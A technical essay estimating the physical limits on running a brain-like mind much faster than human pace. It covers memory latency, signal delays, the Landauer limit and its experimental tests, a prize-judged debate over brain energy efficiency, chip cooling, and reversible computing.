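| Memory | Size | Access time in clock ticks |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1, beside each processing unit | 256 kilobytes | 30–40 |
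| Level 2, shared by the whole chip | 50 megabytes | 273, rising to 508 under heavy use |
| Main memory, on separate chips | 80 gigabytes | 659 |

Level 2 is 200 times larger than level 1 and takes about eight times as long to reach, which lies between the cube root of 200 (about 6) and the square root (about 14). Main memory doesn't fit this pattern, since it is 1,600 times larger than level 2 but takes only 2.4 times as long to reach. This is possible because none of these memories is close to the geometric limit. At 2 GHz, 659 ticks last 330 nanoseconds, in which a signal could go 25 metres and back, but the memory is only centimetres away. Most of the time is spent finding the right location and moving data through the circuits along the way. Distance still has a visible effect, even within a single chip. *Dissecting the NVIDIA Hopper Architecture through Microbenchmarking and Multiple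 Level Analysis* (2025) found that nearer sections of level 2 returned data sooner than farther ones.

Access times have also been slow to improve. Thürmer and colleagues found that accessing the level 2 cache took 276 clock ticks on the H100 and 277 on the much newer B300.

If a simulated brain has 10¹⁴ synapses and stores one byte for each, it needs 100 terabytes. That would fill the main memory of 1,250 H100s, or the level 2 cache of two million. Keeping everything in cache would make memory access faster, but the machine would be far wider and signals would take longer to cross it.

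One solution is to store each connection strength beside the circuit that uses it, as the brain does. Frank and Knight argue that any large enough computer should have a similar layout, a mesh of small processors that communicate only with their neighbours. Each processor should be about as wide as the distance a signal travels while the processor does a minimal piece of work. In 1997 that distance was several feet, so the idea had little practical use, but at 100 GHz light travels only 3 millimetres per tick. A three-dimensional mesh has more processors within a given distance than a flat one, so the time to sort n items grows as the cube root of n rather than the square root. For a million items, those roots are 100 and 1,000. However, heat escapes less easily from a thick machine.

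Memory also sets a minimum size for the mind. Sandberg's 1999 review includes an estimate that molecular memory could hold 5 × 10²¹ bits per cubic centimetre. The 100 terabytes would then fit in a cube about 54 micrometres wide, roughly half the thickness of a sheet of paper. Even if the cube held no processors, the time signals take to cross it would limit S to about 4 billion with the fastest axons, or 80 billion with the slower ones. Switching at the bond-energy ceiling would allow 50 billion for very simple neurons, so either signal delay or switching speed could set the lower limit. Heat would limit such a machine to far lower speeds.

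### Waiting for the outside world

The size of the machine doesn't affect how long a mind waits for a response from outside the machine. *Solving AI Foundational Model Latency with Telco Infrastructure* (2025) gives typical round trips of 50 to 150 milliseconds between users and data centres, and more than 200 milliseconds between continents. To a sped-up mind, each wait would seem longer in proportion to the speedup.

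| Round trip | Clock time | As it feels at S = 1,000 | As it feels at S = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| User and data centre | 50–150 ms | 50–150 seconds | 14–42 hours |
| Other side of the Earth | 0.25 seconds | 4 minutes | 3 days |
| The Moon | 2.6 seconds | 43 minutes | 1 month |
| Far side of the Earth's orbit | 2,000 seconds | 23 days | 63 years |

Better networks can't shorten these waits much. The far side of the Earth is 20,000 kilometres away along the surface, so a round trip through ordinary fibre takes at least 0.2 seconds. At the full speed of light it would take 0.13 seconds, which is still a day and a half for a mind at S = 1,000,000.

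Keith Henson, an engineer and early campaigner for space settlement, uses delays like these in *Transhumanism and the Human Expansion into Space* to argue that fast minds would gather in small communities. (He overstates the waits for the Moon and the far side of the orbit, which he gives as two months and 2,169 years.) If people can tolerate a two-second delay in conversation, minds at S = 1,000,000 have to live within 300 metres of one another. Henson imagines each mind in a ten-centimetre cube on the surface of a sphere 300 metres across, which has room for 28 million. Each tenfold increase in speed cuts the possible population a hundredfold, to 280,000 at S = 10,000,000. The limit applies only to live conversation, so minds could still send letters and finished work anywhere, and a mind could slow itself down to talk to someone far away.

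A fast mind could also avoid many waits by keeping copies of the data and software it needed. At S = 1,000,000, a connection that carries a gigabyte per second would seem to the mind to deliver a kilobyte per second, and a one-megabyte book would seem to take about 17 minutes to arrive.

Sensors are a further problem because they collect less light or sound per sample when they sample more often, as Sandberg describes in the 2018 review. Suppose each pixel of a camera catches 10,000 photons per frame at ordinary speed, with random variation of about 1%. If the camera gave a mind at S = 1,000 the same number of frames per subjective second, each pixel would catch ten photons per frame, with variation of about 30%. At S = 1,000,000, each pixel would catch an average of one photon per hundred frames, so nearly every pixel in a frame would be black. Brighter light, larger lenses or fewer frames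 per subjective second would help.

Motors and other moving parts are slower still. Sandberg estimates the time between a command and its observed effect as

2L/v + KL,

where L is the size of the moving part, v is the signal speed and K measures how sluggish the part is for its size. For a one-metre robot arm that takes 0.2 seconds to move, the signals account for only 13 nanoseconds. At S = 1,000,000 the signal delay would feel like 13 milliseconds, and the movement would seem to take more than two days. Smaller parts respond faster, but even an arm one millimetre long, with the same K, would keep the mind waiting for over three minutes.

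## The least energy a computation must use

A mind that runs faster carries out more operations per second, so it gives off more heat unless each operation uses less energy. In ordinary computing, the minimum energy per operation depends on the Landauer limit, the least heat a machine can release when it erases one bit of information. At room temperature the limit is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Reilly and Lloyd put the energy of one operation in a modern transistor at 10⁻¹⁶ joules, about 35,000 times the limit. Physicists and engineers disagree about how much of that gap anyone could close.

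### Where the limit comes from

Rolf Landauer proposed the limit in 1961. The argument starts with a memory that is equally likely to hold a 0 or a 1. Resetting it to 0 merges two possible states into one. Entropy measures how many states a system could be in. For W equally likely states, it equals k ln W, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin). The reset therefore lowers the memory's entropy from k ln 2 to k ln 1, which is zero.

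By the second law of thermodynamics, total entropy can't fall on average, so the surroundings have to gain at least k ln 2. When heat Q flows into surroundings at temperature T, their entropy rises by Q/T. The heat must therefore be at least

Q = kT ln 2.

At 300 kelvin, this is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, or 0.018 electronvolts (eV).

*Information and thermodynamics* (Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto, 2015) points out that the same loss occurs whenever a device's output does not determine its input. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from three pairs of inputs. A NOT gate, which turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, loses nothing. Ordinary chips contain many gates like AND, and they also constantly overwrite old results.

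The limit is proportional to temperature, so a machine cooled with liquid nitrogen to 77 kelvin could erase a bit with about a quarter of the heat released at room temperature. On Earth this saves no energy overall, because even a perfect refrigerator would use up the difference pumping the heat out to room-temperature surroundings.

### Experiments with a single particle

The heat is so small that nobody tested the limit directly for about fifty years. Bérut and colleagues built a one-bit memory from a glass bead two micrometres wide, floating in water. A laser beam that jumped between two points 10,000 times a second created two traps about a micrometre apart. The bead stood for 0 in the left trap and 1 in the right. To erase the bit, the team weakened the laser until the bead could cross between the traps, moved the water so that its drag pushed the bead left, and then restored the laser's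 power. They repeated this a few hundred times at each setting and calculated the heat from the bead's path.

The slower the erasure, the less heat it released. Extrapolating to an infinitely slow erasure gave 0.72 kT, compared with the theoretical limit of kT ln 2, or about 0.693 kT. The limit applies only to the average over many runs. Some single runs released less heat than the limit, and a few absorbed heat, because the water molecules happened to knock the bead in the right direction.

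In that experiment the bead sometimes ended up in the wrong trap. *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap* (Jun, Gavrilov and Bechhoefer, 2014) reports complete erasure with a smaller particle. A camera tracked the particle, and a computer adjusted the electric force on it every 10 milliseconds so that it moved as if it were in one of two wells separated by a high barrier. In the slow limit, erasing the bit took 0.71 ± 0.03 kT of work. In a control, the researchers lowered and raised the barrier without pushing the particle to either side. The particle had two possible states both before and after, so no information was lost, and the work was only 0.05 kT. This is good evidence that the work of erasure comes from merging the states rather than from handling the particle.

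Other teams have obtained similar results with different kinds of memory. *Heat production and error probability relation in Landauer reset at effective temperature* (2016) reports agreement with the limit for a tiny mechanical lever that can rest in two positions. *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* (2019) describes a test with a single atom, and another in which moving charge through a resistor, without erasing any information, released much less than kT ln 2 of heat. *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025) describes an exception, an experiment with two unequal wells in which erasing a bit could take less than kT ln 2 of work. This doesn't break the second law, since the entropy within each well also counts.

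These measurements leave out the energy used by the equipment. Bérut and colleagues' laser ran at 15 milliwatts or more, so during a ten-second erasure it used at least 5 × 10¹⁹ times the Landauer limit. A practical computer would need controls that are nearly as efficient as the memory.

### Why fast erasure costs more

The experiments approached the limit only by erasing slowly. Bérut and colleagues' results fit the formula

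heat = kT ln 2 + B/τ,

where τ is the time they spent pushing the bead and B is 8.15 kT-seconds. By this formula, a ten-second push releases 1.5 kT, about twice the limit, and a five-second push releases 2.3 kT. If the formula held down to one millisecond, the heat would be more than 8,000 kT.

The extra heat comes from friction. Dragging a bead a distance d in time τ takes a force proportional to its speed, d/τ. The heat is this force times the distance, so it's proportional to d²/τ, and halving the time doubles it.

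Proesmans, Ehrich and Bechhoefer (2020), in *Finite-time Landauer principle*, worked out the least work W that a fast erasure can take, assuming complete control over the forces on the particle:

ln 2 + σ²/(2Dτ) ≤ W/kT ≤ ln 2 + 2σ²/(Dτ).

Here σ² is the variance of the particle's starting position and D measures how quickly it wanders on its own. The best method Proesmans and colleagues found for very fast erasure pushes a particle from the wrong side just over the boundary and lets it settle later. The particle travels half as far as it would to the middle of the other well, so friction produces a quarter of the heat. They calculated that the extra work in three earlier experiments was three to six times the minimum. No laboratory could copy the ideal method exactly, because it needs forces that change instantly.

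Friction could eventually limit how fast a mind can run. If a machine erases each bit ten times faster, friction adds ten times as much heat per bit, and the machine also erases ten times as many bits per second. Once friction produces most of the heat, running ten times faster therefore takes a hundred times the power.

Electronic memories would reach that point at much higher speeds than beads in water. Because the extra heat depends on the square of the distance, a memory 10 nanometres across would produce 10,000 times less than one a micrometre across, even if its particle diffused no faster. *Finite-time Landauer principle beyond weak coupling* (Rolandi and Perarnau-Llobet, 2022) studies a bit that consists of the presence or absence of a single particle, such as an electron. Its result suggests that erasing such a bit takes at least about ħ/kT, where ħ is Planck's constant divided by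 2π. At room temperature that is 25 femtoseconds, about 13,000 times shorter than one tick of a 3 GHz clock, so in principle erasing bits at today's clock rates could take little energy. But 25 femtoseconds is 25 times longer than the shortest switching time that molecular bonds allow, so erasure could limit the speed of a machine with switches that fast.

### Why real switches use thousands of times the minimum

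Jun and colleagues put the lowest switching energies of 2014 at about 1,000 kT. Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training, explains much of the gap between this and the theoretical minimum in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses*. A transistor blocks or admits electrons by raising or lowering an energy barrier. Electrons at room temperature have random thermal energies of around kT, so some leak over a low barrier. For the transistor to switch reliably, the barrier has to move by about 20 kT, which takes roughly 500 millivolts.

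If only one electron were involved, that would still take little energy. But each transistor also has to charge the whole wire leading to the next ones to the same 500 millivolts. In a conventional chip, charging and discharging a wire once turns CV² of energy into heat, where C is the wire's capacitance and V the voltage. With the capacitance Byrnes assumes for future chips, a wire one micrometre long would use 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules, nearly 8,000 times the Landauer limit. About 280 electrons have to flow onto the wire to carry one bit.

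### How far chips could improve

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), which its publisher calls a rough research note, uses the Landauer limit to estimate how energy-efficient a chip could be. At that limit, one joule can erase about 3 × 10²⁰ bits. A typical operation in an AI model takes in two 8-bit numbers and produces one, so it erases 8 bits. Forethought allows a little more for intermediate results and rounds the total to ten erasures, which gives 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule. Chips in early 2025 performed about 10¹³ operations per joule, which leaves room for a three-millionfold improvement. Forethought also cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the current type of chip technology could improve only about 200-fold.

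Ten erasures is too few for a conventional circuit. A textbook design for multiplying two 8-bit whole numbers contains 64 AND gates, 48 small circuits that add three bits and 8 that add two, for a total of about 320 gates, including those inside the adding circuits. If the chip overwrites every gate's output when it starts the next multiplication, it erases up to 320 bits. The limit then drops to about 10¹⁸ operations per joule.

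Physics does not require as many as ten erasures, however. Much of the work in a neural network consists of multiplying a signal by a connection strength and adding the product to a running total. As long as the signal and the strength are still in memory, a machine using whole numbers could undo the addition by subtracting the same product, so the addition loses no information. Reversible computers would use this to avoid most erasures. Forethought's figure is therefore best read as a rough target for very good irreversible machines.

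The energy per erasure is just as uncertain as the number of erasures. Jacob Cannell's *Brain Efficiency* puts the practical minimum for a fast and reliable bit at about 1 eV, which is 56 times the Landauer limit. The table shows how much these assumptions matter. Its last column gives the power, excluding memory and wiring, that a brain-like mind would need at S = 1,000,000 if each synaptic event took one operation and the brain had 10¹⁴ of them per second.

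| Assumption | Operations per joule | Improvement on 2025 chips | Power at S = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 erasures at the Landauer limit | 3 × 10¹⁹ | 3 million | 3 W |
| 320 erasures at the Landauer limit | 10¹⁸ | 100,000 | 90 W |
| 10 erasures at 1 eV | 6 × 10¹⁷ | 60,000 | 160 W |
| 320 erasures at 1 eV | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 2,000 | 5 kW |
| Chips of early 2025 | 10¹³ | 1 | 10 MW |

### The dispute over the brain

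If the brain already works close to the limit, a conventional machine that does the same work can't use much less energy per thought. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, argued in late 2021 that the brain is about half a million times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit, because neurons have to pump thousands of ions in and out of each stretch of fibre before they can fire again. Cannell quotes the passage in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* and rejects it, estimating that the brain is within about a factor of ten of the limit for conventional machines.

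The two figures differ so much mainly because they imply different minimum energies for a synaptic event. A brain that uses 10 to 20 watts for 10¹⁴ synaptic events per second uses 1 to 2 × 10⁻¹³ joules on each event, or 35 to 70 million times the Landauer limit. Yudkowsky's figure of half a million would be right if each event needed about a hundred erasures. Cannell thinks each event needs at least about 10,000 eV, enough for more than half a million erasures at the Landauer limit. From this, Cannell calculates a minimum of 0.1 to 1 watt for all the brain's synapses and a similar amount for its wiring, compared with actual consumption of about 10 watts.

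#### Reliable bits near 1 eV

Cannell's first premise is that a bit needs a high energy barrier to survive thermal noise. The chance that noise carries a bit over a barrier of height E is roughly e^(−E/kT). This is about 2% at 0.1 eV, which is too high for long calculations, and about 2 in 10¹⁷ at 1 eV. Cannell assumes that the machine loses the full barrier energy whenever it erases a bit.

The pseudonymous writer DaemonicSigil challenged that assumption in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*. The energy that holds a bit in place doesn't have to turn into heat, since a machine could recover part of it during the erasure. Only kT ln 2 has to be lost, even if the erasure is very reliable. DaemonicSigil later simulated a procedure that removes the barrier before erasing the bit. It failed about once in 10¹⁵ attempts and released only 0.81 kT, but took about 1,200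 times as long as the particle's natural time for jumping between states. A machine could make up for the delay by running many erasers in parallel, because its next thought wouldn't have to wait for them.

Cannell replied that every conventional computer dissipates all of the energy, and that recovering it would require reversible computing, which may never be practical. Cannell also argued that kT ln 2 applies only to an erasure that is infinitely slow or fails half the time.

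The part about failure is wrong. For an erasure that succeeds with probability p, Bérut and colleagues give the limit as

kT [ln 2 + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)].

This is zero if p is one half, and it reaches kT ln 2 only when the erasure always works. Jun and colleagues' experiment supports the formula. Their barrier was 13 kT high and their erasures were complete, yet the work still fell to 0.71 kT. Cannell is right that getting so close to kT ln 2 takes a long time. 1 eV is a reasonable figure for chips as engineers build them, but thermodynamics doesn't require it.

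#### Analogue synapses

Cannell's second premise is that a synapse multiplies signals in analogue form, by letting a varying number of charged particles through. A count of N particles varies randomly by about √N, so 8-bit precision (one part in 256) takes about 256², or 65,000, particles. Cannell rounds this up to 100,000 and allows 0.1 eV for each. This number of particles is close to estimates of how many ions cross the membrane when a synapse passes on a signal, which Cannell takes as support for the model.

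DaemonicSigil objected that nothing in physics requires analogue multiplication, and that a digital machine could multiply two 8-bit numbers and then erase both for less than 0.32 eV. That is about 20,000 times less than the 6,000 eV that DaemonicSigil attributed to Cannell's method. Cannell called the argument nonsense because it left out the energy needed for reliable bits and for the wires inside a multiplier.

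Whether digital multiplication saves much energy depends on the other two premises. The 320-gate multiplier has roughly 2,000 transistors. If each used 1 eV, and the wires between them used ten times as much again, as Cannell suggests, one multiplication could take about 20,000 eV. Digital circuits would then have no advantage at 8 bits. If a machine could erase bits near the Landauer limit and send them using little energy, DaemonicSigil's objection would hold.

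Cannell's assumption that synapses are precise to 8 bits is a weaker point in the estimate. Measurements in the hippocampus, a region important for memory, suggest an average of around 5 bits. At that precision, the same argument requires only about 1,000 particles, and the minimum energy falls by a factor of 64. Cannell accepts that most synapses are less precise than 8 bits, but argues that the most precise ones account for most of the energy.

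#### Energy lost per nanometre of wire

The third premise is that a signal loses energy all the way along a wire. Cannell pictures a wire as a row of tiles about a nanometre long, each of which uses 0.1 to 1 eV to pass the bit on. That comes to between 10 and 100 femtojoules per bit per millimetre (a femtojoule is 10⁻¹⁵ joules), which matches real chips well. For roughly a million kilometres of nerve fibre carrying ten bits per second, this gives the 0.1 to 1 watt for the brain's wiring.

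However, DaemonicSigil pointed out that thermodynamics sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit but not for moving one. A hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy. Cannell had already exempted light signals and superconducting wires, but considers both impractical inside a chip. Light needs components about a thousand times larger than the smallest electronic ones.

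Byrnes argued that the tile picture is wrong even for ordinary wires. When the voltage at one end of a short wire rises over a tenth of a nanosecond, the voltage along the whole wire rises at almost the same time. The wire never holds a row of separate bits, so there are no states to merge and the Landauer limit doesn't apply to each nanometre.

Byrnes argues that wires use so much energy because they have to operate transistors. A wire could carry a clear signal at about 0.7 millivolts, but the transistor at the end needs 500. Energy grows with the square of the voltage, so chips use about 500,000 times more than the wires require. Byrnes estimates that a wire at 500 millivolts uses about 10 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, so ordinary circuit theory explains the same measurements without tiles. To close the gap, chips would need either a tiny voltage converter at each transistor or a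 new kind of switch that responds to about a millivolt. Laboratories have demonstrated some of the components, but Byrnes doesn't expect manufacturers to adopt them soon.

A commenter on Byrnes's post traced the tiles to papers by Cavin, Zhirnov and others, who used them to model switches packed as tightly as possible. In that model, the energy per tile includes the energy needed to copy each switch's output to several neighbours. For longer wires, the same researchers used the ordinary formula for the energy needed to charge a capacitor.

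The commenter spxtr tested the premise on a commercial product, a rigid coaxial cable, in a calculation that *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* reprints. If one watt of signal at 5 GHz enters 100 metres of this cable, less than a tenth of it comes out and the rest becomes heat. The most data the cable could carry follows from a standard formula in information theory:

bits per second = bandwidth × log₂(1 + signal power / noise power).

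With 5 GHz of bandwidth and only thermal noise, the result is about 160 billion bits per second. Dividing the lost heat by the number of bits and the length of the cable gives 0.05 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, 200 times less than the low end of Cannell's range. Raising the noise a hundredfold increases the figure only to about 0.07.

This is a theoretical best case, and real equipment sends far fewer bits through such a cable. But Cannell's figure for actual coaxial cables is around 5 femtojoules, which is still below 10. The example therefore rules out a universal minimum for signals in metal wires. It doesn't show that chips could do as well, because a coaxial cable is thousands of times thicker than the wires in a chip.

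Cannell's reply focused on that difference in size. Cannell regretted using the word "fundamental" and restated the claim as a trade-off in which a designer can save energy with larger wires or slower signals, but not while keeping everything small and fast. As evidence, Cannell noted that evolution and engineering had arrived at similar values. By Cannell's figures, the thinnest axons use about 100 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, and axons with a fatty sheath use about 5. The similarity is weaker evidence than it appears, because axons and chip wires both work by charging a conductor to a substantial fraction of a volt. A new switch that could work at a millivolt would change the trade-off.

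#### The prize and its result

In April 2023, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who had given a talk on Cannell's ideas, announced a contest in the post *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell’s Brain Efficiency*. The prize was for technical arguments that moved the debate forward, even if they didn't prove Cannell right or wrong. The contest drew more than a hundred comments. In July, Gietelink Oldenziel named Ege Erdil, DaemonicSigil and Byrnes as winners, with $150 each, and also singled out spxtr's comments. Erdil had first suggested looking for a cable that broke Cannell's bound. Cannell paid part of the prize money.

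Gietelink Oldenziel judged the contest as a layman and left readers to draw their own conclusions about the physics, but moved from strong sympathy with Cannell's position to much greater scepticism. The tile model now seemed "likely invalid", although many of Cannell's points about design trade-offs still seemed sensible. Cannell had conceded during the debate that the claim should always read "limits for conventional computation".

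## Removing the heat, and producing less of it

If each operation in an ordinary computer uses the same energy at any speed, a machine that draws power P to run a mind at human pace draws S × P to run it S times as fast. All of that power turns into heat, and the machine can't be spread out very far to cool it, because signals would take too long to cross it.

### A brain hotter than the Sun

*Brain Efficiency* calculates the heat from a computer built like a brain, with a small analogue circuit at every synapse. The computer would draw 10 watts at 1 kHz, which Cannell treats as the brain's own pace, 10 kilowatts at 1 MHz (S = 1,000) and 10 megawatts at 1 GHz (S = 1,000,000). If this heat leaves through 0.01 square metres of surface, as Cannell assumes, the heat flux (the rate of heat flow per unit area) would be 0.1, 100 and 100,000 watts per square centimetre (W/cm²) respectively.

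The Sun's surface gives off about 6,300 W/cm², a sixteenth of the last figure. An object that loses heat only by glowing reaches the temperature

T = (heat flux / σ)^(1/4),

where σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square metre per kelvin to the fourth power. For the millionfold brain, T is about 11,500 kelvin, twice the temperature of the Sun's surface.

Cannell's surface area is too small, however. It is the area of a square 10 centimetres wide, while *Brain Efficiency* elsewhere gives the brain a volume of 1,000 cubic centimetres. Even a sphere, the shape with the least surface for its volume, would need to be 12.4 centimetres wide to hold this much, and its area would be 484 square centimetres, nearly five times Cannell's figure. With that area, the millionfold brain has a heat flux of about 21,000 W/cm² and a temperature of 7,800 kelvin. The conclusion still holds,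 because this is hotter than the Sun's surface.

The error matters more for the ordinary brain. Cannell calculates that without active cooling, the brain's 10 watts would be enough to boil the blood. With the larger surface, a brain that could lose heat only by radiation into a room at 20 °C would reach about 50 °C, which is fatal but well below boiling.

The calculation also underestimates the power a fast machine needs. A transistor needs a higher voltage to switch faster, and the energy it uses per switch grows with the square of the voltage. A chip designed for speed therefore usually uses more energy per operation than one designed to run slowly, and its power rises faster than S.

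### How much heat a coolant can remove

In practice, computers are cooled by a flowing coolant rather than by radiation, so what matters is how much heat the coolant can take from a surface. Nvidia's Blackwell GPU has a power rating of 1,200 watts, according to *Generative Design for Direct-to-Chip Liquid Cooling for Data Centers* (2026). Its successor, Rubin, is rated at 2,300 watts, although Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance* attributes this figure to an unofficial source. HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet* describes Rubin as two pieces of silicon, or dies, of around 800 square millimetres each. If all the power went into those dies, the heat flux would be about 140 W/cm². Some of the power goes to the memory beside them, so the true figure is lower.

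AI chips at full power give off up to about 200 W/cm², with hot spots near 1,000 W/cm² (Electronics Cooling, 2025). Frank and Knight wrote in 1997 that ordinary chips rarely gave off more than 100 W/cm². The heat flux of chips in everyday use has therefore changed little in three decades, though their total power has grown greatly.

A chip has to be hotter than its coolant for heat to flow between them, and the difference is

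temperature difference = heat flux / h,

where h is the heat transfer coefficient, a measure of how well the coolant picks up heat. The team writing in Electronics Cooling built a device only five millimetres high that sprays jets of water at a hot surface. It reached an h of 8 W/cm² per degree, so a surface giving off 200 W/cm² would be 25 degrees hotter than the water.

Colder coolant can remove more heat. The same article gives 80 °C as the limit for reliable operation. With that value of h, water at 20 °C could remove 480 W/cm² before the chip became too hot, but water at 45 °C could remove only 280. A designer who cared only about speed would probably choose colder water. Nvidia has nevertheless chosen warm coolant for its Rubin systems. Parker (2026), in *Hotter Than a Hot Tub*, explains that liquid cools every part of these systems, without fans, and that it can be as warm as 45 °C,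 which greatly reduces the energy a data centre spends on cooling.

At higher heat fluxes, the silicon's own thermal resistance limits cooling. *Generative Design* models a chip one millimetre thick with a thermal conductivity of 148 watts per metre per kelvin. Conducting 200 W/cm² through that thickness requires a temperature difference of about 14 degrees, and 3,000 W/cm² would require about 200 degrees, more than any working chip could withstand. Researchers therefore cut channels into the chip so that coolant flows about a tenth of a millimetre from the circuits, which reduces the 200-degree difference to about 20.

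A team at Peking University used such channels to remove 3,000 W/cm² while using only 0.9 W/cm² for pumping, according to Babar (2025) in *Next-Gen Cooling*. The structure has a layer that distributes the coolant, a layer of tiny jets and a layer of channels with zigzag walls, as Zhou, Zhou and Yue (2026) describe in *A review of simulation, measurement techniques, and development in chip thermal design*. *Highly energy-efficient manifold microchannel for cooling electronics* (2026) describes a device that removed more than 2,000 W/cm² with room-temperature water while keeping the test chip below 100 °C. At 1,180 W/cm², that device removed 106,000 times as much energy as its pumping used.

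Pumping power is therefore not the main obstacle. Zhou and colleagues note that such experiments generally use test chips with built-in heaters. They add that manufacturers have yet to adopt the channels widely because the channels can clog, need high pressure and are hard to build into a chip's packaging. The research company HRL offers a data-centre cooler that is closer to everyday use and can handle 400 W/cm², or 3 kilowatts from a single die.

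The table applies these figures to Cannell's brain-like computer, which draws 10 watts at human pace, and assumes that coolant flows over the whole surface of the 12.4-centimetre ball.

| Cooling | Heat flux | Highest S for the ball |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chips of 1997 | 100 W/cm² | 4,800 |
| AI chips at full power | 200 W/cm² | 9,700 |
| HRL's cooler | 400 W/cm² | 19,000 |
| Channels in the chip, 2026 | 2,000 W/cm² | 97,000 |
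| Channels in the chip, Peking University | 3,000 W/cm² | 145,000 |

Even these speeds are possible only if heat reaches the surface easily. In a solid ball of silicon giving off 100 W/cm², the centre would be about 210 degrees hotter than the surface. This is why chips are thin and flat, and why a designer who wants more speed has to spread them out.

### The joint limit from heat and distance

Sandberg described this conflict between cooling and signal delay in 1999. Some illustrative arithmetic shows roughly where the two problems meet.

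Suppose the machine is a flat square with sides of length L, and coolant can remove q watts from each unit of its area. The square has to be large enough to lose its heat:

L² ≥ SP / q.

It also has to obey the size limit from signal delay, where v is the speed of the machine's signals and τ is the time a signal takes to cross the brain:

L ≤ vτ / S.

One example is a machine that needs P = 20 watts at human pace, with q = 100 W/cm², signals at half the speed of light and τ = 1.5 milliseconds, the time the fastest axons would take to cross the brain. At S = 10,000, it can be anywhere from 45 centimetres to 22.5 metres wide. At S = 100,000, it must be between 1.4 and 2.25 metres wide. At S = 200,000, cooling requires a width of at least 2 metres but signal delay limits it to 1.1 metres, so no size works.

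The two limits meet at

S = (q v² τ² / P)^(1/3),

which is about 140,000 in this case. The machine would be 1.65 metres wide and draw 2.7 megawatts.

A less efficient machine reaches the limit at a much lower S. If running the mind at human pace took 20 megawatts, about as much as a large supercomputer uses, S could not exceed about 1,400. At that speed the machine would be 165 metres wide and would need 27 gigawatts, the output of about 27 large nuclear reactors, so its owners would run out of electricity long before they reached the physical limit.

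*Brain Efficiency* gives an estimate between these two. Cannell supposes that GPUs simulate a brain-sized network and, at every step, read 10¹⁵ bits of connection strengths from memory 3 centimetres away. Moving the bits would take about 3 kilojoules per step, or 300 kilowatts at 100 steps per second. The table shows S for all three machines at today's typical heat flux and at the Peking University record, with fast and slow axons.

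| Power at human pace | 100 W/cm², τ = 1.5 ms | 3,000 W/cm², τ = 1.5 ms | 100 W/cm², τ = 30 ms | 3,000 W/cm², τ = 30 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 W | 140,000 | 420,000 | 1 million | 3.1 million |
| 300 kW | 5,500 | 17,000 | 41,000 | 130,000 |
| 20 MW | 1,400 | 4,200 | 10,000 | 31,000 |

S grows only as the cube root of energy efficiency. If engineers cut the energy per operation a thousandfold, the mind could run ten times faster. Running ten times faster produces ten times as much heat and shrinks the permitted width tenfold, which reduces the cooled area a hundredfold. Together these effects raise the heat per unit of cooled area a thousandfold, cancelling the improvement. Halving the energy per operation raises S by 26%. Even the three-millionfold improvement that Forethought considers possible in principle would raise S only by a factor of about 144.

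Most of the assumptions behind these numbers are generous. The formula assumes that energy per operation doesn't depend on speed or wire length, and that signals travel in straight lines and lose no time in switches or circuits. The delay between two GPUs in the same rack limits S to about 1,900 with the fastest axons, however good the cooling is. If wires ran parallel to the sides of the square, the longest path would be twice L, and S would be lower by a factor of 1.6.

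A heat flux of 100 W/cm² over a whole machine is also more than today's data centres achieve. A Rubin rack holds 72 GPUs, which would draw 166 kilowatts at 2,300 watts each. If the rack occupies about 0.7 square metres of floor, that is roughly 24 W/cm², excluding aisles. The megawatt racks that HRL envisages would give off about 140 W/cm² over the same floor area.

### Running coolant through a solid block

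A rack already stacks its chips in three dimensions and pumps liquid between them. A designer could go further and build a solid block of circuits with fine channels running through it. The channel walls would have so much surface area that heat would pass easily into the coolant, and the limit would be how much heat the coolant could carry out.

A cubic centimetre of water absorbs about 4.2 joules for each degree it warms. If channels take up half of the block's cross-section, and water flows through them at one metre per second and warms by 50 degrees, it removes about 10,000 watts per square centimetre of the face where it enters. Frank and Knight cite the same figure for a system of branching channels that Eric Drexler, an early theorist of nanotechnology, designed for slabs up to a centimetre thick.

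With q at 10,000 W/cm², the joint limit for the 20-watt machine rises from 140,000 to about 630,000. The machine would be a cube 36 centimetres wide, producing nearly 13 megawatts of heat. If each channel were a tenth of a millimetre across, pushing the water through would take about 11 atmospheres of pressure, and the walls would have to transfer only about 1.4 W/cm² to the water. This would be demanding but not absurd. Manufacturing the block and replacing its failed parts would probably be harder than cooling it.

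Letting the coolant boil could remove more heat, since turning a liquid into vapour takes much more energy than warming it. Zhou and colleagues estimate a possible gain of about ten times, but report that the boundary between liquid and vapour can become unstable and that the coolant may spread unevenly among the channels.

Even with channels, heat removal still depends on the block's outer area, because the coolant has to enter and leave through the outside. Frank and Knight generalize this by noting that any material can hold only so much entropy per unit of volume, and can carry it out only as fast as the material moves. If a machine produces a fixed amount of entropy with each operation, its maximum operations per second can therefore grow no faster than its outer area, however thick it is. One of their more speculative examples is a coolant that carries one bit of entropy in every atom-sized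 volume and moves at one metre per second. At room temperature it would remove about 290,000 W/cm², and the joint limit would be about 1.9 million.

### How reversible computing recovers energy

The other approach is to produce less heat. An ordinary chip charges a wire by suddenly connecting it to the supply voltage. Current rushes through a transistor with a large voltage across it, and half the energy from the supply turns into heat. The other half turns into heat when the chip discharges the wire.

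A reversible chip raises the supply voltage gradually, so that the wire's voltage follows close behind and the voltage across the transistor stays small. If the wire has capacitance C, the transistor has resistance R and the voltage rises to V over a time T, the current is CV/T. The heat is the square of the current times R times T, or

heat = CV² × RC/T.

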